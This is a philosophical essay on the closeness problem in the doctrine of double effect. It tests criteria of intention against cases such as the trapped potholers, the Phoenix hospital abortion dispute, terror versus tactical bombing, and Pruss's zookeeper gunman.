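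O'Brien and Koons would instead say that people intend more than they plan. On their rule, someone who exercises a basic power, such as moving a hand, intends anything that people acting in those circumstances normally know to be an essential constituent of what they are doing. A surgeon could not then limit what they intend by planning narrowly, but we would still have to decide whether the child's death is an essential constituent of the crushing or only a result that is certain to follow.

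### The strict view in the cave

Finnis, Grisez and Boyle do not discuss the potholers in their reply to critics, but their reasoning seems to apply. The potholers could propose to clear the opening with dynamite, and the fat man's death would not help them do that. They would still light the fuse if he were already dead, and they would be glad if the blast threw him out alive. So they need not intend his death in either version, and the ban on intentional killing does not forbid the blast.

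The potholers would still have to be fair to the trapped man. If he is going to drown with the others, the explosion would shorten his life by a few minutes, and it may well be fair to use it. If rescuers are coming for him, using it looks unfair, because his companions would be saving themselves by killing someone who would otherwise live. Foot's own comparisons suggest roughly these judgements, so a defender of the strict view can accept the excuse she mocked and still condemn the potholers when the man could have lived.

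The disadvantage is that intention no longer explains the verdict. Under the absolute ban, it would not matter whether five people or five hundred were behind the fat man. If his death counts as a side effect, someone could argue that killing him becomes fair when enough people are in the cave, and a defender of the strict view would have to answer that argument on its merits.

### Phoenix

St Joseph's Hospital and Medical Center, a Catholic hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, faced a dispute of this kind in November 2009. A woman in her twenties, eleven weeks pregnant with her fifth child, came in with pulmonary hypertension, or high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Catholic affiliation stripped from hospital* (2010), doctors said that she was almost certain to die without an abortion and that they had no chance of saving the child. According to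 the ACLU, the hospital's ethics committee, which included Sister Margaret McBride, decided that the bishops' directives for Catholic hospitals permitted an abortion if the woman wanted one. She chose to have the abortion and survived.

In May 2010, Thomas Olmsted, the Bishop of Phoenix, announced that McBride's part in the decision had automatically excommunicated her. *Sister Excommunicated Over Abortion*, in America, reported that the hospital's leaders wrote to him that they would have saved the pregnancy too if they could have. On the strict view, this is evidence that they did not intend the child to die. Olmsted relied on the distinction between directly taking a life in an abortion and indirectly causing a death, for example by removing a tumour from the mother's womb.

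The American bishops' Committee on Doctrine took up the case in June in *The Distinction Between Direct Abortion and Legitimate Medical Procedures* (2010). Some people, it noted, thought the abortion was indirect and therefore legitimate, while others thought that Catholic teaching sometimes permits even direct killing. In the text reprinted by the National Catholic Reporter, the committee found nothing intrinsically wrong with "surgery to remove a malfunctioning organ", but held that surgery to end an innocent person's life can never be justified. The Phoenix patient's womb was not diseased, and the surgeons relieved the strain on her body by ending the pregnancy.

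The committee also quoted the directive on abortion, which, as Beliefnet reproduces it, defines abortion before viability (the stage at which a child can live outside the womb) as the "directly intended termination of pregnancy". The doctors could say that they did not intend the child's death, but they did intend to end the pregnancy, because that was how they meant to save the woman. So even a strict account of intention would not have helped them. The directive also counts as abortion any procedure whose "sole immediate effect" is to end a pregnancy before viability, and this test depends on what the procedure causes, not on what the doctor wants.

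Defenders of a rule written this way don't need to say how close ending a pregnancy is to killing the child. But they do have to explain why ending a pregnancy as a means of saving the mother is always wrong, even when nobody intends the death. They could say that it amounts to killing the child, but then they would again have to explain how close the two are. The same problem arises in the 1895 case of Titius, whom the Holy Office told to stop even though he tried to deliver the child alive.

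The hospital and the bishop did not settle their disagreement. McBride gave up her post as vice president for mission services in May 2010, but *Frequently Asked Questions* (2011), published by the hospital's owner, Dignity Health, lists her as a vice president in another role and says that the hospital strongly supports her. On 21 December 2010, after months of talks, Olmsted decreed that St Joseph's could no longer be considered Catholic. Dignity Health continued to describe what its doctors had done as life-saving care.

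## The terror bomber who needs people only to seem dead

A surgeon who crushes a child's skull to save its mother would be glad if the child lived, so we can at least see why he might deny intending its death. Terror bombing is a harder test for the strict view of intention, because almost everyone who accepts double effect is certain that a terror bomber intends to kill.

In June 1940, British orders still required bomber crews to identify their targets and aim at them. By November, Bomber Command was telling crews to aim at the centre of a city. Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* describes how this change led to a standard pair of cases in philosophy. The *terror bomber* kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The *tactical bomber*, also called the strategic bomber, destroys a munitions factory and knows that the raid will kill civilians nearby.

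In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) compared a tactical raid with a terror raid that kills the same number of civilians, ten thousand, with the same probability and for the same good end. If the tactical raid may be permissible and the terror raid may not, the difference has to come from what the pilots intend. Bennett doubted that this difference matters morally. He also argued that, on the best account of intention he could find, the terror bomber doesn't intend the deaths either.

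### A question for both pilots

Bennett took from Anscombe the idea that what people intend depends on which of their beliefs supply their reasons for acting. We can therefore ask whether each pilot would have been less likely to fly if he had believed the raid would kill no civilians.

Whether each bomber would still fly if he believed that nobody would die depends on which of his other beliefs we let him change. If he changes none of them, the terror bomber still thinks that the raid will break morale, and the tactical bomber still thinks that it will destroy the factory, so both would fly. If he changes every belief causally connected to the deaths, neither would. The terror bomber would reason that morale will hold if nobody dies, and the tactical bomber would reason that if nobody dies, his bombs must have missed. To separate the two, we have to let them revise only their beliefs about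 what the deaths would *cause*. The terror bomber then calls off his raid because he was relying on the deaths to break morale, while the tactical bomber still flies because he wasn't relying on them for anything.

Bennett agreed that this difference in intention is real but could not see why it should matter morally. Both bombers would be glad to hear that many civilians had died, the terror bomber because morale will fall and the tactical bomber because the deaths show that he hit the factory. Each would still prefer to achieve his aim without killing anyone. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies that the tactical bomber wants the deaths only as evidence, after he has acted, and that such a wish does not normally lead him to act. This seems right about the psychology, though Bennett could still ask why it makes the terror raid worse.

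### The union and the bodies

Bennett's argument about what the terror bomber intends begins with a harmless case. A politician wants to prevent a trade union from calling a strike in December, so he breaks it up. He is sure that it will never recover, but he needs it broken up only for December. He would have done the same if he had expected it to recover in January.

Killing a union means putting it out of action for good, which combines putting it out of action through December with keeping it out of action afterwards. Bennett assumes that nobody intends a combination without intending each part of it. The politician did not intend to keep the union out of action after December, so he did not intend to kill it, although he knew that he was killing it. Most people would probably accept this description of him.

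But death is permanent too. The terror bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be "inoperative" only for long enough to make people believe that they are dead, and for that belief to last until the war ends. He would still fly the raid if he thought that the victims would all get up again after the surrender. By the reasoning that worked for the politician, he intends to put their bodies out of action for a time and merely foresees that they will be dead.

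The terror bomber knows that the people he kills will not come back to life, but this does not show that he intends their deaths. The tactical bomber also knows that people near the factory will die, and double effect depends on the claim that foreseeing a result with certainty does not make it intended. Giving up that claim would let us say that the terror bomber intends the deaths he causes, but we would have to say the same of the tactical bomber.

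Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher, had pointed out that a pilot may think only of killing people, without separating the two parts of killing in his mind. If so, we should not say that he intends one part and not the other. Bennett replied that the pilot needs only some thought of the difference, even a whimsical one, such as imagining the raid as a film played backwards. Harman's suggestion seems to imply that most real pilots intend to kill, but it would still excuse a pilot who had thought of the difference.

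Another suggestion is that a death happens at a particular moment, say one minute past noon, and that the pilot intends that event. Bennett answered that nobody can aim at a particular event that has not happened yet, only at an event of some kind. We would then have to show that the pilot aims at a death and not a temporary collapse, which is the original question. A special rule that nobody can separate a permanent change into "for now" and "afterwards" would imply that the pilot intends to kill, but it would also imply that the politician intends to kill the union.

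Bennett called his own conclusion about the bomber absurd and did not believe it. He took it as evidence that no clear account of what people intend as a means will agree with what we ordinarily say about them, and that the idea of intending something as a means therefore has no place in basic moral theory. He noted that someone could accept the conclusion and say that the terror bomber intends something else bad, the lengthy disintegration of civilians' bodies. He said he would be astonished if any of the moralists did so, but Warren Quinn later revised the doctrine so that it no longer requires an intention to kill.

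### Killing as a way to make people look dead

Delaney thinks there is a much simpler answer. A convincing scene of slaughter may be enough to demoralise the enemy, but the bomber needs a way to produce it. He could in principle have used holograms or mind-altering drugs. Instead he makes people look dead by killing them, so killing them is one of his means.

This is the natural thing to say about most terror bombers. It resembles what Finnis and colleagues say about the spy who needed only his guest's silence but chose to get it by killing her. But it shows only that a bomber can choose death as his way of making people seem dead, not that he must. Bennett's bomber could say that his victims will look dead because the blast leaves them lying motionless in the ruins, and that they would look the same if they were going to recover.

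Mark Johnston, commenting on Delaney's doctoral dissertation, devised a case in which the deaths clearly contribute nothing to ending the war. The enemy's commanders are in an impregnable fortress and can see only video screens that register whether a nuclear weapon has gone off over a civilian target. If one has, they will surrender. The attackers detonate weapons over some small civilian targets, and the war ends. The screens register only explosions, so the commanders would have surrendered even if the inhabitants had secretly left the day before.

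Delaney accepts that his simple answer does not work here, since the killing does not produce the appearance. The attack still seems just as bad as ordinary terror bombing. Harman suggested, without necessarily endorsing the idea, that if someone acts to make something appear true and foresees that the same act will make it true, we could count him as intending to make it true for the purposes of double effect. Delaney objects that this adjusts the concept of intention to get the verdict we want. *Plans and their Accomplishment* supports a similar division, in which double effect requires only that the agent not intend the bad effect, and a separate account of intention determines when he does.

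In 2006, Delaney preferred to say that detonating the weapon and killing the inhabitants are so close that a rational person who intends the first also intends the second, though he admitted that he could not define this closeness. By the time of *The Doctrine of Double Effect* (Delaney 2015), he had conceded that one way of supporting this idea went too far, because it counted foreseen deaths as intended by the pilot whenever they were a strong reason not to act. The deaths near a munitions factory are always a strong reason not to bomb it, so the tactical bomber would intend them too. Delaney now calls the closeness problem "technically intractable" and thinks that hard cases simply need judgement.

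### Bratman's three marks of intention

In 1987, the philosopher of action Michael Bratman approached the two pilots differently, by asking how an intention affects the rest of a person's planning. In his version, the terror bomber attacks a school and the strategic bomber attacks a munitions plant beside a school. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces his remark that he was mainly interested in the common-sense psychology, not the moral principle. Di Nucci sets out the three roles Bratman gives to an intention, which we can use as signs that a result is intended.

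The first mark of intending something is having to work out how to bring it about. The terror bomber has to work out what time of day to attack and what sort of bomb will kill the children. The strategic bomber has to work out how to destroy the plant, but not how to kill anyone at the school. Bennett's bomber, who needs the children only to seem dead, will also want to know when they are in class, but his problem is how to make observers believe they have died. A bomb that killed them all but left everyone thinking the school had been empty would be useless to him.

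An intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. Suppose moving some troops would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. The terror bomber cannot order the move without giving up his plan, but the strategic bomber can order it and ought to be pleased. Bennett's bomber would also have to refuse if the enemy would know the children were safe, but he could agree to let rescuers secretly carry survivors away and hide them until the surrender.

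The third mark of intention is that people keep pursuing what they intend when circumstances change. If the terror bomber learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, he will try to follow them, while the strategic bomber will carry on to the plant. Bennett's bomber will follow the children too, and he will bomb again if he sees them walking out of the ruins. But if he alone knows that some of them are alive in a cellar, he has no reason to go back.

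All three marks distinguish Bennett's bomber from the strategic bomber, but they do not show that he intends the deaths. In any realistic raid, he would plan almost exactly as someone who intended to kill would, because killing the children is his only way of making them seem dead. His plans would differ only if there were secret rescuers or a hidden cellar. A defender of double effect could fairly reply that a person can intend a means even if he would give it up for a kinder one. A surgeon intends to amputate a leg even if he would cancel the operation if he heard of a new drug. But this reply leaves open whether the bomber's actual means is killing the children or only laying them out in the rubble.

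Johnston's attackers differ more sharply from the terror bomber. They would not pursue inhabitants who had escaped unnoticed, and they could allow a secret evacuation. By Bratman's criteria for intention, they do not intend the deaths any more than the strategic bomber does.

Bennett had already considered something like the third mark. If you survive the tactical raid, the pilot may be glad to see you stagger to your feet, whereas the terror bomber would have a reason to drop another bomb on you. Bennett replied that the doctrine is supposed to apply even when the deaths are certain, in which case no second attempt arises. He added that the tactical bomber also uses all his skill to stay on a path that leads through your death, by evading air defences and repairing his bomb sight. The second reply seems weaker, because the tactical bomber would not follow you if you left the factory. The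 first shows that the terror bomber may never have to act on his readiness to hunt you down, but it is less clear that this makes the readiness morally irrelevant.

The marks describe a pilot's plan, which may reveal little about his character. Bratman allowed that the strategic bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option. Di Nucci concludes that we may then have no reason to think one pilot better than the other, and asks what could make their raids morally different when the damage is the same.

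### Whether a pilot should examine his own intentions

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that a person's intentions matter for judging the person, but not for whether the act is permissible. McMahan (2009) examines her argument in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* using the case of two pilots who drop the same bombs on the same military facility, beside a children's hospital. One wants to destroy the facility. The other bombs it only because the explosion will be large enough to demolish the hospital and terrify the enemy.

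Suppose one of the pilots asks us beforehand whether he may drop the bombs. If permissibility depends on intention, we apparently have to say that he may if he would be aiming at the facility, but not if he would be aiming at the children. Thomson calls this a "queer performance". She cannot believe that a pilot should decide by "looking inward for the intention with which he would be dropping them". In her view, the answer depends on what the bombs will do. Bennett similarly thought intentions help us judge people for what they have already done, but someone deciding what to do needs rules about actions, not intentions.

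McMahan agrees that nobody should settle the question by introspection. A conscientious pilot usually has no fixed intention that he could inspect until he has decided whether the raid is permissible. The terror bomber has already formed the intention to terrorise the enemy, so he may want to know whether he can drop the bombs *for that reason*. Both sides agree that terrorising the enemy does not justify killing the children, and McMahan concludes that the pilot may not act on that reason. This makes the advice much less odd. Thomson could still reply that the facility justifies the raid whether or not this pilot cares about it.

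T. M. Scanlon argued that permissibility concerns the options we can choose between, and that we cannot choose what to see as a reason. He imagines a woman who saves a man she hates, only because his death would enrich his heir, who is her political opponent. She may clearly save him, even if she cannot bring herself to do it for his sake. McMahan answers that double effect does not require people to act for the best reason, only not to act for a wrongful one, and that saving a life to keep money from an opponent is not wrongful. He also objects that Scanlon's argument implies that someone who could easily save a stranger, but did not see her need as a reason, would have no duty to save her. Even if we can't choose what to see as a reason, we can deliberate about reasons, and a pilot can decide to attack the facility for its military value.

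The philosopher Frances Kamm raises another objection, that the victims have no complaint about the pilot's intention if another pilot could permissibly have killed them in the same way. In reply, McMahan describes a man who could save someone from a murderer only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of his own bones. He is permitted to refuse, but he then shoots the victim himself so that the murderer does not damage organs that could save other people. The victim would have died at the same time anyway, yet it still seems wrong to kill him. If so, a fact about the agent can make an act wrong without making things worse for the victim. This is a good reply to Kamm and Thomson, who think that killing is often worse than letting die, but it has no force against Bennett, who rejected the moral importance of that distinction too.

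McMahan's view has an awkward consequence when a commander must choose between a well-intentioned pilot who will probably miss and a highly skilled one who wants to kill the children. McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot, although that pilot will act impermissibly. He explains that we are responsible mainly for our own intentions and have comparatively little reason to prevent other people's bad ones. A critic might take this as a sign that the bad intention makes the pilot worse but not the raid.

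Critics of the doctrine also have to explain what makes terrorism wrong, if not the intention to kill innocent people. Bennett accepted that terror bombing might be permissible if the pilot had considered the cost to civilians and looked for less lethal alternatives. Scanlon held that an attack that kills civilians is permissible only if it brings a military advantage. McMahan tests this with a government that will surrender automatically if support for the war falls below a certain level in a referendum. A bomber kills enough of the war's supporters to make that happen. McMahan argues that a military advantage is valuable only because it helps to win a just war, so if Scanlon's rule allows deaths caused in gaining that advantage, it should also allow deaths that win the war directly. Scanlon could answer that these deaths bring about the victory and are not by-products of an attack on something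 else, but McMahan doubts that this causal difference matters once we ignore intention. Bennett's argument also applies to this case, since the bomber could say that he needed his victims only to miss the vote.

William FitzPatrick has tried to keep double effect while avoiding Thomson's objection. As Delaney reports his proposal, an act is permissible if a good enough end could justify it without requiring anyone to intend something illicit as a means. A pilot could then ask whether such a justification is available instead of examining his own intentions. The man who bombs the facility to kill the children would act permissibly, since another pilot could have dropped the same bombs to destroy the facility. Delaney finds the proposal plausible but doubts that it is what the traditional doctrine means. He thinks an intention can be part of what an act is, as it is in murder.

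FitzPatrick's version also makes Bennett's argument more dangerous to the doctrine. Traditionally, a terror bomber who chooses killing as his means of frightening the enemy acts wrongly, even if another pilot could have carried out the same raid with a narrower plan. If it is enough that a justification is available, the bomber's actual plan no longer matters. Someone could have bombed the same civilians intending only that they seem dead until the surrender, so the raid would be permissible for every pilot unless putting the civilians' bodies out of action is itself an illicit means.

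## Proposed criteria of closeness and the case that none works

A magnate who always tells the truth promises to give billions to famine relief, enough to save a million lives, if someone buys a gun, sneaks into his zoo at night and kills the first mammal they see. A man agrees, and the first mammal he sees is the zookeeper, whom he shoots dead. At his trial for murder, he says that he intended to kill a mammal, not a human being, and that he didn't care what kind of mammal it was.

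Alexander Pruss devised this case in *Plans and their Accomplishment*. We might answer Bennett's bomber by saying that he makes people seem dead by killing them. That answer doesn't work against the gunman, who admits that he meant to kill and denies only that he meant to kill a human. If he is right, the death of a human being is a side effect of his plan, and a million lives seem a good enough reason for it.

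Pruss first considers a quick reply. Everyone can see that the gunman's excuse is sophistry, which suggests that he did intend to kill a human. If he did, the case is not a counterexample to double effect. A counterexample requires an agent who does not intend the evil but whose act is wrong because of it. Such cases are hard to find, because whatever persuades us that the act is wrong tends to persuade us that the agent intended the evil.

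Pruss still thinks that the zookeeper is such a case. A person's intentions have to help explain his actions. The gunman fired because he had seen a mammal, and he aimed at the heart because a shot there kills mammals. If he had mistaken the keeper for a bear, he would not have intended to kill a human. He knows that the keeper is human, but this knowledge makes no difference to what he does, so it is hard to see how it could change his intention.

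We can test proposed criteria of closeness on four cases: the gunman; the potholers, who blow up the man blocking their way out; Bennett's bomber, who needs civilians only to seem dead; and the tactical bomber, who destroys a factory and kills people who live nearby. Most defenders of double effect want to say that the tactical bomber does not intend the deaths he causes and that the others do, though defenders of the strict view would disagree about the potholers.

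### Certainty and necessity

The simplest criterion is that a person intends any harm he is certain will follow from what he plainly intends. This gives the desired answer about everyone except the tactical bomber, who may be as certain of the deaths as Bennett's bomber. Double effect would then cover only risks of harm. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, takes both Anscombe and the later Bennett to accept a limit of this kind, giving the distinction a role only where the harm is likely but not inevitable.

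FitzPatrick himself rejects the limit. Suppose someone turns a runaway trolley away from a crowd and onto a side track, where she can see it is certain to kill one person. She can't call the death an accident, but it is no part of her plan. Everyday examples support him. *Niebezpieczne związki* (Chyrowicz 2023), a Polish survey of the debate, reports one from Lawrence Masek, who defends a strict definition of intention. Lumberjacks know their saws will make noise, and they wear ear protection against it, so they hardly intend the noise.

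Warren Quinn, following a suggestion of Hart's, understood a harm as too close if actions of that kind invariably came with harms of that kind. Quinn thought this idea was open to counterexamples. FitzPatrick thinks it was the wrong idea altogether, because what matters is how the harm is related to the means in the particular case. The woman who switches the trolley onto a side track, where it kills someone, would not intend that death even if every side track in the country had somebody on it.

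In *The Act Itself* (1995), Bennett considered two kinds of necessity. Under the *causal* criterion, a person who intends one state of affairs also intends whatever it inevitably brings about. Chyrowicz explains that this makes the deaths in both kinds of bombing intended, as well as the death in the hysterectomy that Catholic moralists allow. Under the *logical* criterion, a person intends a further state of affairs only if it is absolutely impossible to have the first without it. This counts too little as intended. God could restore a crushed skull, and in some possible world crushing a skull might be the start of a treatment, so the surgeon who performs a craniotomy would not intend the child's death. The criterion would also clear Bennett's bomber, and the gunman too, because the first mammal in a zoo need not be human. The potholers' case is less clear. A man in small pieces may be dead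 by definition, but not if death has to be permanent, since God could put him back together.

Bennett proposed a criterion somewhere between the two: two results are bound together when it is inconceivable, in the everyday sense, that one should happen without the other. An ordinary person finds it inconceivable that someone burnt to ashes could recover. But we can imagine bombs accurate enough to spare a factory's neighbours, or a machine that keeps a very young fetus alive outside the womb. Bennett admitted that his criterion was "rather loose".

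The test gives reasonable results for the potholers and the two bombers, but it does less well when a pilot bombs an arms store in the basement of a block of flats. We can imagine the residents surviving, but their deaths seem too close to the destruction of the building for the pilot to claim not to have intended them. The test also depends on what people can conceive, which varies. By this test, a surgeon who removed a pregnant woman's womb before anyone had thought of an artificial one would presumably have intended the child's death, while a surgeon who performed the same operation for the same reason today would not.

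### One event under two descriptions

Foot's first reply to Hart was that crushing the child's skull and killing the child are a single event. This suggests that a person who intends an event also intends any event identical with it. Bennett objected that the result then depends on how we count events, and that neither way of counting them helps.

If we count events *coarsely*, flicking a switch, causing an explosion and making a noise may all be one event. The explosion of the tactical bomber's bombs is then the same event as the killing of the civilians, so if he intends the explosion, he intends the killing. If we count events *finely*, there are at least as many events as there are descriptions with different meanings. The deaths of the civilians are then a different event from the deaths of the civilians as a means to peace, and even an ordinary terror bomber can say that he intends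 only the second.

A criterion of closeness might separate events by when and where they happen. This would separate the factory's destruction from the deaths nearby, but if we divide time finely enough, it could also separate a bomb's impact from the deaths in a terror raid, since a child whose skull is crushed may die a fraction of a second later. Bennett thought no defender of double effect would take such divisions seriously.

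Pruss answers the objection to coarse events by arguing that the explosion and the deaths are different events, because the explosion causes the deaths and nothing is identical with its own effect. The tactical bomber does intend an event that kills people, but such an event need not be evil in itself, since almost anything, even writing a letter of recommendation, can cause a death in the wrong circumstances. This answer seems right, and it removes half of Bennett's dilemma.

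Pruss points out another problem with a criterion based on identity. Suppose Marcus kills Cicero so that Tully will have less competition as a writer, not realising that Cicero is Tully. There is only one death, which Marcus intends as Cicero's, but it would make no sense to say that he intends to kill Tully for Tully's benefit. A person can intend an event under only one of two descriptions that fit it, as Anscombe had argued about the man at the pump.

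### Judging what the agent accomplishes

Pruss therefore proposes that we look at what people accomplish instead of what they intend. A person accomplishes whatever actually carries out his plan, and he accomplishes it under every true description. So Marcus accomplishes Tully's death, but not the feeding of the worms that eat the body, because his plan would have gone just as well without them.

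Pruss calls something a *basic evil* if it is bad in itself and not because of its connection with something else. On his revised principle, an action is intrinsically wrong because of a basic evil if and only if the agent accomplishes that evil. If a gunman plans to kill the first mammal he sees and carries out the plan by killing a zookeeper, he accomplishes the death of a human being, whether or not he cares that the victim is human.

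The principle covers more than what the agent intends. If a chief executive tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and the subordinate bombs a competitor's offices, the executive has accomplished the bombing even if she never expected it. Someone can also accomplish an evil without being to blame. Suppose Fred pumps chlorine under a door to kill a noisy animal. He thinks it is a rat, but it is his neighbour Jennifer. If he doesn't care whether it is a rat, Pruss thinks that he accomplishes her death and acts wrongly, but that he may not be culpable for killing her if his ignorance was not his fault. If the gunman had missed, he would have accomplished no death, so Pruss adds that it is wrong to try to do wrong.

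This is the most convincing treatment of the zookeeper, but it deals less well with harms that the agent's means cause. Suppose someone throws a large bystander in front of a trolley to save several people. The plan requires the bystander's body to absorb the trolley's energy, which causes his death. Since a cause is distinct from its effect, the thrower does not accomplish the death. Bennett's bomber could use the same argument about the injuries that leave his victims lying motionless, and perhaps the potholers could use it about the damage to the trapped man's body. Pruss counts decapitation as an evil in itself, so he could probably say the same about blowing a man to pieces, but it is less clear that he could say it about the harm to the bystander or the bomber's victims.

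For the bystander, Pruss adds a second rule, that it is typically wrong to accomplish something that is itself a grave danger to an innocent person who has not consented to it. The person who throws the bystander does this, whereas someone who diverts a trolley onto a side track accomplishes only a change of route, which is dangerous because somebody happens to be there. But Pruss does not regard endangering someone as a basic evil, and his rule has exceptions, for instance where we can presume consent. A defender of an absolute ban would have to accept that a non-absolute rule now covers some of the most troubling cases.

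The proposal also requires us to know which accomplishments are identical. Pruss largely leaves this to future work. He is sure only that we can't divide them as finely as propositions, because double effect would then justify almost everything.

### What the harm consists in

FitzPatrick accepts that a person can cause a harm without intending it, but not when the harm *consists in* what the person intends. On his criterion, a harm is too close to the intended means if the state of affairs intended as a means constitutes the harm rather than merely causing it, provided that the agent knows of this relation and that it holds by nature rather than by convention.

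The potholers' dynamite causes the trapped man to explode and causes him to die. His death consists in the explosion of his body and is not a separate event that the explosion causes. FitzPatrick compares this to shooting at a target, where nobody can aim at a spot on the target without aiming at the target. When someone turns a trolley, by contrast, the turn leads to a death further down the track but is not part of that death.

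He excludes conventions because of cases like grading. Suppose a university rule takes financial aid away from any student who gets an F. A teacher who knows this and gives an F might seem to intend the loss of aid. But the university made the rule, and she can say that she is only giving the grade the student deserves. The potholers have no similar defense, because blowing a man up kills him whatever rules anyone has made.

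The criterion gives the desired answer in all four test cases. The death of the mammal in the zoo is the keeper's death. Bennett's bomber intends his bombs to hit people in a way that makes them look dead. FitzPatrick thinks that, with ordinary lethal bombs, this is too closely related to killing them for the bomber to intend only the appearance. The tactical bomber intends to destroy a factory, which causes his victims' deaths but does not constitute them.

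FitzPatrick does not define constitution by necessary and sufficient conditions, and doubts that anyone could do so usefully. There will be borderline cases, but they do not prevent us from recognizing clear ones. That is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, but a more serious difficulty is that the criterion gives odd answers in some clear cases. If a woman cuts an attacker to distract him while she escapes, and he bleeds to death the next day, his death is a separate event, and FitzPatrick says that she need not intend it. But if she stops him with a blow to the head that kills him at once, his death seems to consist in what she did to stop him. In Aquinas's case of self-defense, whether the defender intends to kill would then depend on how quickly the attacker dies.

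FitzPatrick's criterion also doesn't settle how to describe a bomber's means, though its verdict depends on the description. Suppose an *area bomber* flattens a whole district to kill one militant. FitzPatrick holds that destroying an area constitutes destroying the people in it, as erasing a computer file erases the text it contains, so the area bomber can't treat the other deaths as side effects. He adds that terror bombing is probably worse still, because the terror bomber seeks out civilians and uses them. The area bomber might say that he intended only to hit the militant, and needed to destroy the rest of the district no more than the tactical bomber needed to destroy the houses near the factory. FitzPatrick replies that the area bomber's weapon works by destroying the whole area. But then a tactical bomber with a large enough bomb also destroys an area, and we still have to decide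 whether his means was destroying the factory or destroying the district.

Chyrowicz objects that the hysterectomy may also count as constitutive. Removing a womb does not normally kill a child, but it does when the womb contains one too young to live outside it. FitzPatrick answers that the removal of the womb and the death of the child are different events because they happen to different objects. But a district and its residents are also different objects. He could reply that a bomb destroys everything in an area, whereas the surgeon only removes the womb, but then the difference in objects would not be what decides between the cases.

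A defender of the strict view would also question the comparison with the target. The witness in Finnis and colleagues' example knows that her speaking will partly consist of stuttering. If she doesn't intend to stutter, a known and natural constitutive relation is not always enough to make a result intended.

### Bad news

According to Chyrowicz, Ralph Wedgwood argues in *Defending Double Effect* (2011) that we have a stronger reason to avoid an act if one of its intended effects is a bad state of affairs than if a similar state of affairs comes about unintended. He thus avoids asking whether the agent intends a death. He counts a state of affairs as bad if a person of good character, relying on what is generally true in moral matters, would think it bad news that it had happened, and if things turn out badly in the particular case in roughly the way that such a person would expect.

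If such a person hears that a trolley has hit a man, that is bad news even before they learn whether he died, so someone who throws a man in front of a trolley intends something bad. Hearing only that a trolley has moved to a side track gives such a person no reason for alarm. The potholers intend to blow a man's body apart. That would be terrible news whatever else they want, so Wedgwood doesn't need to show that they intend his death.

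It is difficult to decide how much the news should include. Chyrowicz attributes to Di Nucci, and to Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, the objection that a good person would also be dismayed to hear that a trolley had moved to a side track *with a worker stuck on it*. Wedgwood could answer that the worker's presence is not part of what the agent intends. This works for the trolley, but the gunman could likewise say that he intended the death of the first mammal he saw, and not that the mammal be a man. News of that death is mildly sad at worst if it leaves out that the mammal was a man.

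The table shows how the criteria apply to the test cases, assuming the deaths are certain. "Intended" means the death counts as intended. For Pruss's proposal, the table shows whether the agent accomplishes the death, and for Wedgwood's, whether the agent intends something seriously bad.

| Criterion | Gunman at the zoo | Potholers | Bennett's bomber | Tactical bomber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer most defenders want | Intended | Intended | Intended | Not intended |
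| Certainty | Intended | Intended | Intended | Intended |
| Causal necessity | Intended | Intended | Intended | Intended |
| Logical necessity | Not intended | Disputable | Not intended | Not intended |
| Bennett's inconceivability | Unclear | Intended | Intended | Not intended |
| Identity of coarse events, as Bennett counts them | Intended | Intended | Intended | Intended |
| Identity of fine events | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended |
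| Pruss's accomplishment | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| FitzPatrick's constitution | Intended | Intended | Intended | Not intended, if his means is only the factory's destruction |
| Wedgwood's bad news | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |

### Nelkin and Rickless against the solutions

In *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015), Nelkin and Rickless argued that the proposed solutions to the closeness problem fall short. Chyrowicz reports several of their objections. Delaney held that some results are too close for a rational person to intend one without the other, and they found this as imprecise as Bennett's appeal to what is inconceivable. They also objected that Masek's strict definition of intention removes the contrasts that double effect was supposed to explain, such as the one between craniotomy and hysterectomy.

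Alison Hills accepted that the potholers could intend only to blow up their companion, but argued that they probably intend to kill him. If he survived, he would be in a dreadful state, and most people would think it kinder to make sure he died. Nelkin and Rickless object by applying the same reasoning to the craniotomy. A compassionate surgeon would not want a child to live on with a crushed skull, so he would have a reason to intend its death, while a callous surgeon would not. The more the surgeon cared about the child, the more likely he would be to break the rule against intentional killing.

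Nelkin and Rickless also criticise T. A. Cavanaugh, who expanded Bratman's three marks of intention to five. The surgeon chooses his instruments in order to crush the skull, so by these marks he clearly intends to crush it. They reply that the marks don't explain why he can't intend to crush the skull without intending to kill the child.

These objections show that particular proposals fail, are vague, or give strange results. They don't prove that no criterion could succeed, though the number of failures is some evidence for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution has emerged. Its example is an abortion and a hysterectomy, each performed to save the mother's life. It is hard to see why the death of the fetus should be intended in one case and a side effect in the other.

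### Doing without a criterion

Cavanaugh answers the objection about the skull by arguing that it is already wrong to intend a grave injury to an innocent person, so he deliberately avoids calling craniotomy a killing. If he is right, it doesn't matter how close the injury is to the death. David Černý, another defender of double effect, similarly argues that crushing the skull is a mutilation that does the child no good, so it fails the doctrine's first condition before the question of the death arises. He regards the closeness problem as a pseudo-problem.

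In *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect*, Stuchlik (2017) replies to Nelkin and Rickless and, according to Chyrowicz, defends Cavanaugh's position. In his later book, *Intention and Wrongdoing*, Stuchlik keeps a narrow account of intention and argues that it does not have the absurd results critics expect, even for Bennett's bomber. He bases double effect on solidarity with other human beings, which people violate when they harm someone as an end or a means. A criterion of closeness would be needed only if the narrow account left us unable to condemn plainly wrong acts, and he thinks critics have exaggerated how often this happens.

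This approach is strongest where the agent plainly intends a terrible injury, as the surgeon and the potholers do. Its defenders still have to show that the intended injury is serious enough to explain the wrong, since we condemn the potholers mainly for killing a man, not for damaging his body. The gunman is a harder case because, although he plainly intends a death, he describes it as the death of an animal, which is not a comparable evil. Defenders would have to show that he intends to kill a human despite his indifference, or find another fault in what he does. Johnston's attackers, who need only a nuclear explosion to register on the enemy's screens, raise a similar problem, because an explosion is not in itself an injury to anyone.

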